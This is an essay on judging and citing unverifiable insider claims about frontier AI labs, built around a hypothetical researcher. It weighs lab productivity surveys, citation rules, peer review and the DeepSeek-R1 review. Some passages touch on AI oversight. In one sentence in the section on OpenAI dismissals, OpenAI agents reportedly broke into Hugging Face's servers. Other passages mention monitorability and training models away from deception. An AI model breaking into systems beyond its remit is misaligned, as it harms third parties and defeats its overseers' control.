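When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its staff in 2025, they reported using Claude in about 60 per cent of their work and being about 50 per cent more productive. In March 2026, it polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as without any AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have kept throwaway scripts out of the answers. Anthropic still thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly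 because of METR's research.

Another Anthropic survey may have been biased in the opposite direction. In early 2026 the company asked 16 employees whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic relied on the answers when it argued that the model posed very little risk of automating dangerous research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems with the survey. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent had to tick the same box as one who thought it was zero. The form also introduced the key question as being about abilities "we don't expect to see".

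Five of the 16 employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with only those five, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but it noted that people may feel pushed towards a reassuring answer in conversation. It also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic's statement was inaccurate. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of its own tests and months of public use.

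Ruth would have the same difficulty if she followed up only with insiders whose answers surprised her. She might talk them round without noticing.

### What OpenAI's measurements add

In January 2026, Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, said that AI wrote 100 per cent of his code. OpenAI estimates that in March its researchers' AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, completed only 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without someone stepping in. Task length here means the time a person would need. The estimate had risen to 46 per cent by October. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

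Both Roon and OpenAI could be right, because a researcher can stop typing code while still correcting the agent that types it. OpenAI found in an earlier report in the same series, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. Someone who heard only the "100 per cent" figure might easily have assumed that the agents worked alone.

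Honest colleagues may also disagree about the company as a whole because, in the November figures, agents' success rates vary widely by task. EconoTimes reports a rate of 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. An employee who monitors training runs all day could sincerely tell Ruth that agents now handle nearly everything, while one who writes serving code could say that agents usually fail.

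OpenAI's measurements also have limits. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases whose outcome was uncertain. It found that researchers were running more experiments than before, but they also had far more computing power, so agents were not the only possible cause. The company said the measurements fitted many employees' impression that agents were speeding up research. It did not quantify that impression, so the comparison supports the staff on the direction of the change but not on its size.

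### Motive and access

Owning shares in a lab may bias what an insider says about it. Nolan (2026) reported in June that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when it published its account of AI speeding up its work. Greenblatt thought Amodei had an incentive to make AI progress look fast and to make his own prediction look correct.

Yet the figure Anthropic published that month was lower than the one its leaders had been giving in interviews. Anthropic also warned that the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. More than a dozen people had commented on the text, and some of them could presumably look up the numbers. Greenblatt says he believes precise claims in Anthropic's system cards, the documents that labs publish about a model's tests, because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. METR's review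 gives some reason for caution about formal documents too, although METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence that METR had objected to.

Loyalty may bias staff claims about safety more than money does. Greenblatt thinks some false beliefs about Anthropic have been common among its employees, such as the belief that it would not push the frontier of AI abilities. He also thinks some of its leaders knew these beliefs were false and didn't correct them. If he is right, an employee could sincerely pass on a flattering falsehood about the company. An employee with a grievance might instead make their employer sound worse than it is.

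Access to staff is still useful. No outsider could have told from Claude's behaviour whether it wrote 50 or 90 per cent of Anthropic's merged code, and Greenblatt needed insiders to question the official version. Motive distorts claims most when the speaker can choose what to count. Anthropic staff could have reached 90 per cent without lying, by including the scripts. A report such as "we ran it on one small model and the score didn't move" leaves less room for such choices.

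### Are private remarks more candid?

Most of the errors above come from public statements, and executives speaking in public are promoting something. One could argue that Amodei's record is therefore weak evidence about the accuracy of what Ruth hears from a friend at dinner, who isn't promoting anything.

This is partly right, because someone speaking candidly has no reason to mislead. Greenblatt's private conversations apparently gave him a more sober figure than the interviews did, and Ruth should discount her friend's remark less than she would a chief executive's. But a candid speaker can still be wrong about a number he has never seen. The developers in METR's trial had no product to sell and still misjudged their own speed.

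Public claims also attract correction. When Benioff asked one follow-up question about Amodei's "90 per cent" claim, Amodei qualified it with "on many teams". Greenblatt then disputed the claim in print, and Anthropic eventually published a definition. If Amodei had given Ruth the figure privately, she might still be repeating it uncorrected.

Her friend's "didn't do much" could be any of the three kinds of report. If he saw deception scores for models trained with and without the filter, he was passing on a measurement, and he deserves more trust than a developer guessing how much time AI saved. If he meant that people at the lab had generally lost interest, he was estimating interest across the company from the colleagues he happens to talk to.

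## Citing a personal communication when the source cannot be named

Suppose Ruth rings her friend, and he tells her that he saw the deception scores himself, for one small model trained with the filter and one trained without it. This makes his remark at dinner more useful to her, and she wants to cite it in a paper, but he still doesn't want her to name him or the lab. Editors use the term "personal communication" for something a person told an author that readers cannot retrieve, and almost all of their rules for citing it start with the person's name.

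### Credit, checking and blame

A citation credits whoever did the work, lets readers check that the work supports the claim, and makes someone responsible if the claim is false. If Ruth cites a published experiment, its authors get the credit and anyone can read what they did. The authors are responsible for how well they ran it, and Ruth is responsible only for describing it correctly.

Coast Mountain College's *APA Style*, a library guide to the American Psychological Association's rules, gives this example of a named personal communication: "T. Nguyen, personal communication, February 24, 2020". The citation credits Nguyen and gives Nguyen a reason to object if the author got the claim wrong. Readers cannot retrieve the conversation, but they can ask Nguyen about the basis for the claim.

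Because Ruth has promised not to reveal who her friend is, he gets no credit, and neither do the colleagues who built the filter and ran the experiment. Readers can write only to Ruth, and she can answer only for repeating the remark honestly, because she doesn't know how well the lab ran the experiment. If another group later finds that filtering works, readers won't be able to tell whether her friend was wrong, Ruth misunderstood him, or she made him up.

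Citing an unnamed source is still better than citing none. If Ruth writes "An employee of a frontier lab told us in June 2026", readers know that the claim rests on one person's word, and the date helps them judge whether it is stale. Without the citation, they would have to guess whether she had read, measured or assumed the claim.

### What editors ask for

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has some of the strictest rules. Its members in 2017 included the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *The Lancet*, according to the encyclopaedia article *ICMJE recommendations*. *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (ICMJE, 2025) tells authors to avoid personal communications unless they provide essential information that no public source has. Authors who use one should give the person's name and the date in parentheses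 in the text. For a scientific article, they should also obtain the source's written permission and confirmation that the statement is accurate. The rule seems to still apply, since ICMJE (2026) does not list the section on references among the parts changed in January.

For a personal communication, APA style requires the person's initials and surname and as exact a date as possible. The citation goes in the text, not the reference list, because readers can't retrieve the communication. The University of Huddersfield's *APA 7th Referencing Guide* (2023) adds that an author should cite an interviewee only if the interviewee agrees.

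The Chicago Manual of Style is more permissive about unnamed sources. University of Notre Dame Australia's *Interviews and personal communications* points to a separate section of the manual on interviewees who wish to remain anonymous. Thompson Rivers University's *Unpublished Interviews and Personal Communications* gives the sample footnote "Interview with elementary school teacher, September 5, 2016." Ruth could write "Interview with employee of a frontier lab, June 12, 2026" and her formatting would be correct, but her readers would still have nobody to ask about the claim.

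Publishers also differ on where the citation belongs. Gorraiz (2025) reports in *From Essential to Obsolete?* that Elsevier has authors follow its standard reference style, usually with "personal communication" in place of the publication date.

| | Name | Date | Permission | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Required | Required | Written, with confirmation of accuracy | In the text |
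| APA style | Initials and surname | As exact as possible | Agreement, in Huddersfield's guide | In the text only |
| Chicago style | Usual, with a form for anonymous interviewees | Given in the note | Depends on the author's agreement with the source | In a note, usually with no bibliography entry |

Ruth's friend meets one of the ICMJE conditions, since no public source has his information. He could also confirm that her sentence is accurate. But he refuses to let her use his name, and written permission would be a signed record that he had discussed confidential work. The date could also help identify him if the dinner took place during a conference. If Ruth were submitting to a medical journal that followed these rules, she couldn't cite him as a personal communication.

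AI researchers mostly publish at conferences and as preprints, where the ICMJE has no authority, so nobody will stop Ruth from posting a preprint that cites "an employee of a frontier lab". The medical rules are still a useful comparison because the editors who wrote them had to decide when an uncheckable statement is worth printing.

APA style has a different rule for interviews conducted as part of a study. Royal Roads University's *Citations versus attributions* explains that researchers should not cite participants' quotations as personal communications. They should say in the text that a participant said the words, and keep any promise of anonymity. Ruth could interview fifteen lab employees about data filtering and quote "Participant 4". She would have to request their consent, ask each of them similar questions and explain how she found them, so readers would learn much more about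 her evidence than they would from a dinner conversation. She can't call her friend a participant afterwards, because their dinner wasn't part of a study.

### How often researchers cite personal communications

To count these citations, Gorraiz searched Scopus, a large database of academic publications, for reference lists containing some form of the phrase "personal communication". The search excluded two journals about mobile networks, *IEEE Personal Communications* and *Wireless Personal Communications*, because their titles would have produced too many false matches. It found 95,580 citing documents from 1971 to 2024.

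The yearly number of citing documents peaked at about 5,000 around 2012 and has since declined. Because Scopus grew greatly over the period, Gorraiz also divided each year's count by the number of Scopus publications from that year. This share began to decline in the 1970s and fell faster after the late 1990s. Gorraiz suggests that preprints, online archives and public discussions gave authors something retrievable to cite instead, but the study cannot establish the cause.

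Computer scientists seem to cite personal communications often. They wrote 11.6 per cent of the citing publications, although computer science makes up only 6.24 per cent of Scopus, a ratio of 1.86. Only the social sciences had a higher ratio, at 2.05, and medicine's was 0.56. Gorraiz thinks the reason may be that computer science moves quickly and new results spread by word of mouth before anyone publishes them, which also seems true of research on frontier models.

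But some of the apparent citations may be to papers about telephone networks. Gorraiz's search for "personal communication" near the word "conference" returned 9,972 items, compared with 775 for "email" and 344 for "interview". Gorraiz takes this as a sign that authors often cite what they hear at conferences. The search could also have picked up the proceedings of conferences on personal communication networks, which would inflate the ratios for computer science and engineering in particular.

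A second problem with the method is that APA, Chicago and the ICMJE all keep personal communications out of the reference list, so Gorraiz could count only those that authors listed anyway. Medicine's ratio may be low partly because medical authors follow the ICMJE's rule and name their sources in the text. The falling rate is also weak evidence that researchers now depend less on private conversations, and Gorraiz believes such conversations remain central to research. If Ruth writes "we understand from lab staff" in her introduction, a search of reference lists won't find it.

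### Drug advertisements that cite "data on file"

Researchers have tested whether readers can check what authors cite, a question Gorraiz did not ask, for drug advertisements in medical journals. These advertisements often support a claim with a reference to "data on file", meaning an unpublished document that the drug company holds. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals* (Othman, Vitry and Roughead, 2009) reviewed 24 studies of such advertisements and found that data on file made up 15 to 19 per cent of references where researchers had counted them.

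The most useful of these studies for Ruth covered 438 advertisements from the 1999 issues of ten American medical journals. The advertisements contained 721 different references, 135 of them to data on file. The researchers wrote to the companies for copies, using various names and addresses so that no company would notice one person asking repeatedly. If a company didn't answer within six to eight weeks, they wrote again.

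The researchers made 88 requests and received 37 replies. In 19, the company refused, nearly always because the information was proprietary. The other 18 contained a document, though in three the company said it had held something back. A doctor who asked for the evidence would have got some of it about 20 per cent of the time. The researchers also looked for 400 references from research articles in the same journals and could obtain 397.

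Othman and colleagues give reply rates of 42, 37 and 60 per cent for the three studies that measured them. In the study of 438 advertisements, the reply rate was 42 per cent, but about half the replies were refusals. A reply rate can therefore make company evidence look much easier to obtain than it is.

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring what happens when readers try to follow up a private company source. Ruth's readers would have even less success because, unlike doctors reading a drug advertisement, they don't know which company to ask, and no company has acknowledged holding the data. If they guessed the right lab, it would have no reason to confirm the experiment and might start looking for whoever talked about it.

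Regulators can also see data on file when doctors can't. American drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration proprietary documents if it asks. In Canada, the advertising industry's code required companies to show data on file to the board's commissioner and to give health professionals a summary on request. Frontier labs have begun to admit outside evaluators, but not to check remarks that employees made to Ruth.

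The comparison is unfair to Ruth in another way. A drug company chooses which of its own data to cite and profits if doctors believe them. Ruth's friend gains little if readers believe that a filter failed, and Ruth would show readers the scores if she had them. Her claim may well be more likely to be true than the average advertising claim, though readers are less able to check it.

The researchers who studied the advertisements also cited a personal communication. Their source for the number of advertisements companies submit to the Food and Drug Administration was the director of the division that receives them, and they gave his name, his position and the year. Readers could see why he would know the number and could telephone him if they doubted it.

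### What Ruth owes her friend

Ruth's friend has probably signed a confidentiality agreement. It doesn't bind her, but American trade secret law can make her liable if she publishes a secret knowing that he had a duty to keep it. Even if she faces no legal risk, he may lose his job over a sentence that gains her very little. He should decide whether to take that risk, and he needs to see the sentence first.

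At dinner, he and Ruth agreed only that she wouldn't name him or the lab. He didn't agree to the sentence "an employee of a frontier lab told us that removing stories about deceitful machines does not reduce deception", and he might object that it makes one small experiment sound like a general law. He might prefer "one lab found little effect in a small model", which is safer for him and more accurate. The ICMJE's requirement that the source confirm the statement is therefore useful even when the author can't print a name, because it gives Ruth a second chance to find out what he meant by "didn't do much".

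Written permission protects Ruth if her source later denies the conversation, but it also creates a document that names him. If he replies from his work account, his employer may be able to read it. She could instead show him the sentence that cites him in person and keep a dated note that doesn't identify him. That wouldn't satisfy the ICMJE, and I doubt many editors would accept it as permission, but it would give him a real chance to refuse.

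Removing his name may not be enough to hide him. Suppose his lab has 4,000 employees, 150 of whom work on pretraining data. Twelve of those saw the results of the filtering experiment, and two went to the conference where Ruth had dinner. If he is cited as "a member of a pretraining team, speaking at a conference in June", his managers have two suspects, and they can look up which one used to share an office with Ruth. If he is cited as "an employee of a frontier lab", he could be any of many thousands of people across several companies.

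The details that would help Ruth's readers are often the ones that would expose her friend. In the earlier calculation, a reader's belief in the claim rose from 0.41 to 0.56 if she could say enough about his role to establish that he was reliable. The most valuable detail she could add is probably that he saw the scores himself, but that would cut the number of possible sources from 4,000 to twelve.

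Sometimes the claim alone can identify the source. If only twelve people know that the lab tried the filter, any mention of the experiment narrows the source to those twelve, however vaguely Ruth describes her source. The other eleven may fall under suspicion, and none of them agreed to take part. She could wait until more people know, or make the claim less specific, for example by writing that at least one lab has tried filtering of some kind. If the vaguer claim is no use to her argument, she should leave it out.

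### The OpenAI dismissals

In October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said in a statement that they had handled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. The company replied that the researchers had broken "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

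The three researchers had different jobs, and their accounts differ. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate how a swarm of its AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation, and it gave no specific reasons.

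Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe the other two cases in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. They say that senior people supported this work, and that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but they didn't. She later opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

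The two sides disagree most directly about how clear the rules were. OpenAI called its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Both could be partly right, since a company can have a clear general rule about sensitive information but no settled practice for an unprecedented investigation. Without the company's evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the three broke a rule they should have understood.

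The case is poor evidence that OpenAI punishes people for talking to outsiders about safety. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was her access to the executive's email. But Forlini also quotes her warning that staff who raise concerns or "work closely with outside safety groups" could be next. It is also hard to estimate the risk to Ruth's friend from three dismissals, because nobody knows how many employees talk to outside researchers and keep their jobs.

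It does show that an employee's own belief that a conversation is allowed may not protect him. Korbak and Balesni both had official reasons to deal with outsiders, and both say they followed the norms of the time. Ruth's friend had no official reason to tell her about the filter. If he says "it's fine, everyone talks about this", he may be describing what his colleagues do rather than what the company permits.

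In the letter, the three also denied being the source of an article in *The Information* about a new OpenAI technique that could make models harder to monitor, and said they didn't know who was. They thought the article had damaged their work. Whether or not OpenAI suspected them, they evidently felt they had to deny it. A researcher who prints a private claim can likewise make people she has never met feel they have to deny being its source.

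The three also feared that their dismissals would make former colleagues afraid to speak, and they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. If they are right, Ruth will hear fewer private claims, and a larger share of them will come from people who are unusually bold, aggrieved or careless. Clear rules would help both Ruth and her friend, because he could tell her which parts of his work he is free to discuss.

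### "Use it, but don't say anyone told you"

Now suppose Ruth's friend reads her sentence, gets nervous, and tells her that she can use what he said but must not mention that she had a source at all. She can then no longer warn readers that the claim rests on somebody's word, which was the only remaining use of citing an unnamed source.

Ruth could write "filtering of this kind has little effect on deception" and cite nothing. Readers would probably assume the point was common knowledge or that she had worked it out herself. Later authors could cite her paper for it, making a remark about one small model look like a published finding. If someone asked her how she knew, she would have to refuse to answer or lie. Her friend's permission doesn't solve this, because he can't waive her readers' interests.

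She could instead look for a public source for the same claim. This is fine if the public source would have convinced her by itself. If she thinks it is weak and cites it only because her friend has already persuaded her, she misleads readers about why she believes the claim.

Using the remark to decide what to work on is different. If Ruth drops the filter and tests another method, her results depend on her own experiment, so they are just as good if her friend was wrong about his. Scientists often get ideas from chance remarks and don't list them in their papers. She can also test the filter herself and describe its failure as a hypothesis, as long as her data support her conclusions.

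University of Baghdad's *Acknowledgment of Sources* sets a stricter rule for authors, forbidding them to use or report information from private conversations without the source's explicit written permission. Read literally, this would stop Ruth from using the remark even to choose her next project. But she can hardly forget what she heard, and making her spend four months on an experiment she expects to fail would protect nobody. The rule makes more sense as a ban on presenting someone else's unpublished ideas or data as one's own.

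That ban does limit what Ruth may write. If she tests the filter, she can't claim to be the first, because she believes a lab has already tried it. ICMJE advises authors to avoid claiming priority anyway. She can write "We found no published test of this method", which is true and which readers can check. If her friend suggested testing another method, she also can't describe that idea as a lucky guess.

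Ruth can test whether her argument needs the private claim by deleting it from her draft and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, she can honour her friend's request and say nothing about him. If it doesn't, she needs either his permission to mention a source or a different argument. When a reviewer asks why she didn't try the obvious filter first, she may decline to explain, but she must not invent a reason.

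## What peer reviewers can do with a premise they cannot check

Suppose Ruth takes her friend's word for it and drops the filter. Instead of removing stories about deceitful machines, she adds stories about machines that admit their mistakes. While writing up, she asks a few other lab employees about their employers' practices. She then submits a paper with this abstract:

> Staff at a frontier lab told us that filtering out stories about deceitful machines has little effect on deception. We instead add stories about honest machines. They make up 2 per cent of our pretraining text, which we understand is the most a frontier lab would accept. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of deceptive answers falls from 20 to 15 per cent. A frontier lab pretrains on about 15 trillion words, so it would need about 300 billion words of such stories. No frontier lab adds such stories today,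 so adopting our method would make the leading models more honest.

Four of these claims came from insiders, and peer reviewers cannot check any of them. Reviewers can still work out how much each claim matters by removing it and seeing what follows from the rest.

| Role of the claim | What insiders told Ruth | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Motivating the question | Filtering has little effect | The whole experiment, without her reason for skipping the filter |
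| Choosing the set-up | A lab would accept 2 per cent at most | The result at 2 per cent, which may not be a realistic share |
| Supplying a number | A lab pretrains on 15 trillion words | The share of 2 per cent, but not the 300 billion words |
| Carrying the conclusion | No lab adds such stories | A drop in deception in one small model |

Most of these are easy to fix. If Ruth also trains models on data with 0.5 and 5 per cent honest-machine stories and deception falls by a similar amount, nobody needs to know what share a lab would accept. She can replace the 300 billion words with a range, from 200 billion for a lab that pretrains on 10 trillion words to 600 billion for one that uses 30 trillion. The sentence about filtering can stay, but a reviewer should ask how many people "staff" refers to, since the sentence rests on one man's account of one small model.

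Her conclusion depends on the premise that no lab adds such stories. If the labs already add them, her advice changes nothing. No experiment she can run would replace this premise, so she has to find public evidence for it or cut the last sentence.

A claim's role depends on how the author uses it. If Ruth had written that adding stories works better than filtering, that conclusion would depend on her friend's remark, because she never ran the filter herself. Reviewers should also check the argument with all the private claims removed at once. If two insiders had each told her that no lab adds such stories, her conclusion would still have support with either remark removed, but not with both removed.

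A conclusion can pass this test and still be wrong. Even if Ruth is right about what labs do, a result from a model with 1 billion parameters is weak evidence about far larger models.

### The argument for keeping private claims out of conclusions

A strict reviewer might defend a general rule against conclusions like Ruth's as follows:

1. A claim can support a scientific conclusion only if any competent person is free to criticise it.
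2. People outside a lab cannot criticise a private claim about it.
3. So a private claim cannot support a scientific conclusion.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1942 that scientists treat their findings as common property, the opposite of secrecy, and subject them to organised scepticism. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Helen Longino argued that science is objective to the extent that scientists criticise each other's claims. She thought this required public venues for criticism, shared standards, a community that changes its mind in response, and equal authority for qualified critics. The last condition is clearly not met when only people with friends at a lab can challenge a claim.

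The premise about outsiders is only partly true, since outsiders with enough computing power can rerun the filtering experiment. They are much less able to check the claim that no lab adds honest-machine stories, because it is about the labs themselves. The argument is therefore strongest against claims about lab practice, such as the one Ruth's conclusion depends on.

In light of Hardwig's work, it may seem arbitrary for reviewers to accept Ruth's numbers and reject her friend's. Reviewers already take most data on trust, as the particle physicists he describes did with one another's measurements. No reviewer will retrain Ruth's model to confirm that deception fell from 20 to 15 per cent.

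But Ruth has put her name to her numbers. A reviewer can ask for her training logs, another group can repeat the experiment, and her university can investigate if someone accuses her of making up the results. Few readers will do any of this, but the possibility gives Ruth a reason to be careful. Nobody can check her friend's scores in these ways, and Ruth couldn't produce them if a reviewer asked.

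Another objection is that a ban would hide the influence of private claims without removing it. If reviewers reject papers that mention unnamed lab staff, Ruth will delete her first sentence. She will still have chosen her method because of what her friend said, but her readers will know less about why. This is a good argument against banning any mention of private claims, but it doesn't refute the strict reviewer, who concludes only that such claims cannot support a result. Ruth could keep the sentence about filtering and cut the one about what labs do today. In practice, though, an author who expects hostile reviewers may cut both.

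*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule along these lines for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The paper is mainly about claims that a leading model is safe enough to release. Submitting authors would list every such claim and what a reader would need to evaluate it. By default, they would publish that material. If publication were dangerous, they would show it to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and the claim would count as strong but qualified evidence. If they could not do that either, the claim could appear as context but could not support a conclusion such as "the safeguards are adequate". A paper whose main empirical contribution depended on such a claim would not be suitable for the conference.

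The proposal borrows from the Association for Computing Machinery, which awards papers different badges for available materials, reviewed materials and validated results. Authors can show proprietary materials to reviewers without releasing them. Ruth would find this harder than a lab would, because she has nothing to show a confidential panel except her friend's name.

### What economists, political scientists and mathematicians do

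Economists often study tax records or company data that they are not allowed to publish. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* requires them to say so when they submit a paper. They must also keep the data for at least five years, publish their code, help people who try to replicate the work, and publicly document where the data came from, with contact details. The editors will relax these requirements in rare cases, but the authors must still identify the source to the association's data editor.

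The American Economic Association (AEA) Data Editor gives authors sample wording for asking a data owner's permission to share restricted data privately with the editor, who reruns the analysis and then deletes the data. The AEA generally does not accept a promise to supply data "upon request" if the authors decide who gets it. Its *Previous Data and Code Availability Policy*, which applied until January 2024, required access to be "non-exclusive to the authors", whereas Ruth's access to her friend is almost entirely exclusive to her.

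An AI conference could copy part of this system by having authors name their private sources to one editor. If Ruth's friend consented, the editor could confirm that he exists, works at a frontier lab, saw the scores and stands by Ruth's sentence. In the earlier calculation, a reader of Ruth's paper gave her friend's claim a probability of 0.41. An editor who could vouch for both Ruth and her friend would raise that to 0.63, the same probability Ruth gives it.

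This helps, but less than a data editor helps economists. A data editor can discover that an analysis is wrong by rerunning it, whereas Ruth's editor could only ask her friend the same questions she did. Her friend would also have to trust a stranger with information that could get him fired. He might reasonably refuse, because many people qualified to edit an AI conference work at frontier labs, used to, or hope to.

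Political scientists routinely interview officials who won't speak on the record. In 2012 the American Political Science Association's ethics guide asked researchers to share their evidence and explain how they gathered it, with exceptions for confidentiality. In 2013 Erik Bleich and Robert Pekkanen suggested reporting interviews in a table that gives each person's general position, how the researcher found them, how long the interview lasted and whether it was recorded. The table also lists people who declined or never replied.

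Such a table would make Ruth's abstract easier to judge by showing whether "No frontier lab adds such stories" rests on, say, eight employees of four companies or two friends from the same office. It wouldn't show whether the employees were right, but it would make it harder for Ruth to leave out someone who disagreed. She would have to describe people vaguely enough to protect them.

Mathematicians have argued about a different kind of missing evidence, proofs that have been announced but not written up. In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the mathematician Frank Quinn warned that people who announce such proofs take most of the credit and leave others little reason to complete them. They wanted authors to label a result a conjecture if its proof is incomplete, and to say whether an unpublished work they cite is a complete preprint or only an announcement. One of their cautionary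 examples was a famous theorem by William Thurston about three-dimensional spaces, for which he had never published a full proof.

Thurston replied in 1994 that mathematicians come to trust a result mainly by thinking about it and discussing it with each other, and only partly by checking a written proof. Early in his career he had proved so many theorems in one area so quickly that other people left it. With the later theorem, he put more effort into helping others understand his ideas.

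Thurston's point about mathematics is a good one, but it doesn't help Ruth much. Mathematicians who doubted him could attend his lectures, read his notes and question him until they could reconstruct the argument. Confidentiality prevents this kind of conversation. Ruth can more easily follow Jaffe and Quinn's advice on labelling, by calling her friend's remark an unpublished result that she has not seen. That is more informative than "staff told us".

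### The review of DeepSeek-R1

One of the best documented attempts to review a claim about a lab's training data concerns R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released with a preprint in January 2025. Media reports soon suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on the outputs of OpenAI's models. In September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the preprint, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

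Scientific American reports that, in exchanges with the referees, the authors denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. In response to the referees' comments, they also added details about the kinds of data they had used.

In the paper's supplement, Guo and colleagues write that they pretrained R1's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. They also write that during the final phase of pretraining, "we did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI".

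The deletion test shows that the referees had reason to care. Without the authors' denial, anyone could still download R1 and measure how well it solves problems. But the paper's main conclusion is that a model can learn to reason through reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning to imitate. If R1 had been imitating OpenAI's models, its high scores would be much weaker evidence for that conclusion.

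Besides giving their word, the authors ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model released in August 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Qwen2-Math-7B's mathematics scores rose sharply. Given its release date, it could not have been trained on answers from OpenAI's reasoning models, though it could have been trained on answers from OpenAI's older models. The experiment makes the conclusion about reinforcement learning depend less on R1's training data, but it cannot show what that data contained.

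Guo and colleagues published only samples of R1's training data, so nobody outside DeepSeek can directly check claims about the full set. The supplement also gives R1's training cost as $294,000, based on 147,000 hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour. Readers can't verify the number of hours from the paper, though they can check the multiplication.

Referee Lewis Tunstall told Scientific American that he couldn't be 100 per cent sure DeepSeek's R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples. But he thought other labs' replication attempts showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without them. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called the company's rebuttal "as convincing as what we could see in any publication". Subbarao Kambhampati, another referee, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its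 hand", so that others could verify and improve its methods. However, Science News notes that the base model may have been a good starting point partly because its web data included OpenAI outputs.

The review produced an on-record statement from named authors about a dispute that had been conducted through the press, and other people can now compare it with the company's other statements. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces the passage about web pages and e-books alongside a statement that DeepSeek also licenses proprietary datasets from outside suppliers. The two may be consistent, since e-books can be licensed and the supplement describes only one model, but readers can see both and ask whether they are. No one can examine the reported beliefs of OpenAI's researchers in this way.

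Ruth's reviewers could ask for a precise statement from someone who knows and an experiment that makes the statement matter less, both of which helped here. She can provide the experiment more easily.

### What conferences tell reviewers

Under the NeurIPS (2026) reviewing guidelines, reviewers assess whether a paper's claims are "well supported", for example by theory or experiments, and whether its authors are honest about its weaknesses. The guidelines don't mention private sources, but a reviewer could reject Ruth's last sentence on these grounds alone.

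Other criteria depend on the kind of contribution the authors claim. If Ruth presents her method as an answer to a practical need, reviewers must judge whether that need is real and comes from outside the conference's community. A private claim that only motivates the work could then affect whether the conference accepts the paper. For theory papers, NeurIPS tells reviewers to weigh assumptions partly against the norms of the existing literature. That offers little protection against a mistaken assumption about labs that all researchers in the field share.

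The NeurIPS (2026) main-track handbook requires authors to cite any paper that influenced their submission. The rule doesn't cover conversations, so Ruth could leave out her friend's remark even though it influenced her more than most of the papers she cites. The handbook also says that reviewers should generally reward authors for being open about limitations. A reviewer who followed that advice would not mark Ruth down for admitting that she skipped the filter on one unnamed employee's word.

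Conferences have paid more attention to closed models than to private sources. In recent years, the NeurIPS author checklist has allowed restricted access to models, but other researchers should still have some way to reproduce or verify the results. ACL Rolling Review, which manages reviewing for the main conferences on language processing, has discouraged reviewers from demanding comparisons with closed models unless the paper's claims call for them, partly because outsiders know so little about such models.

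Reviewers hear private claims too. Suppose Ruth is reviewing another group's paper on filtering and, remembering what her friend told her, is tempted to write that labs have already tried this and it doesn't work. NeurIPS asks reviewers who say a paper isn't new to provide references, because authors cannot fairly answer a vague complaint. Ruth has no reference to give, but she can ask whether the filter missed stories in other languages, which the authors can answer. She shouldn't lower their score because of a conversation they know nothing about.

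### A reviewer who knows the premise is false

Suppose Ruth's paper goes to Omar for review. He works at a frontier lab that has been adding stories about honest machines to its pretraining text for a year. He knows her last sentence is false, but his contract forbids him from saying so.

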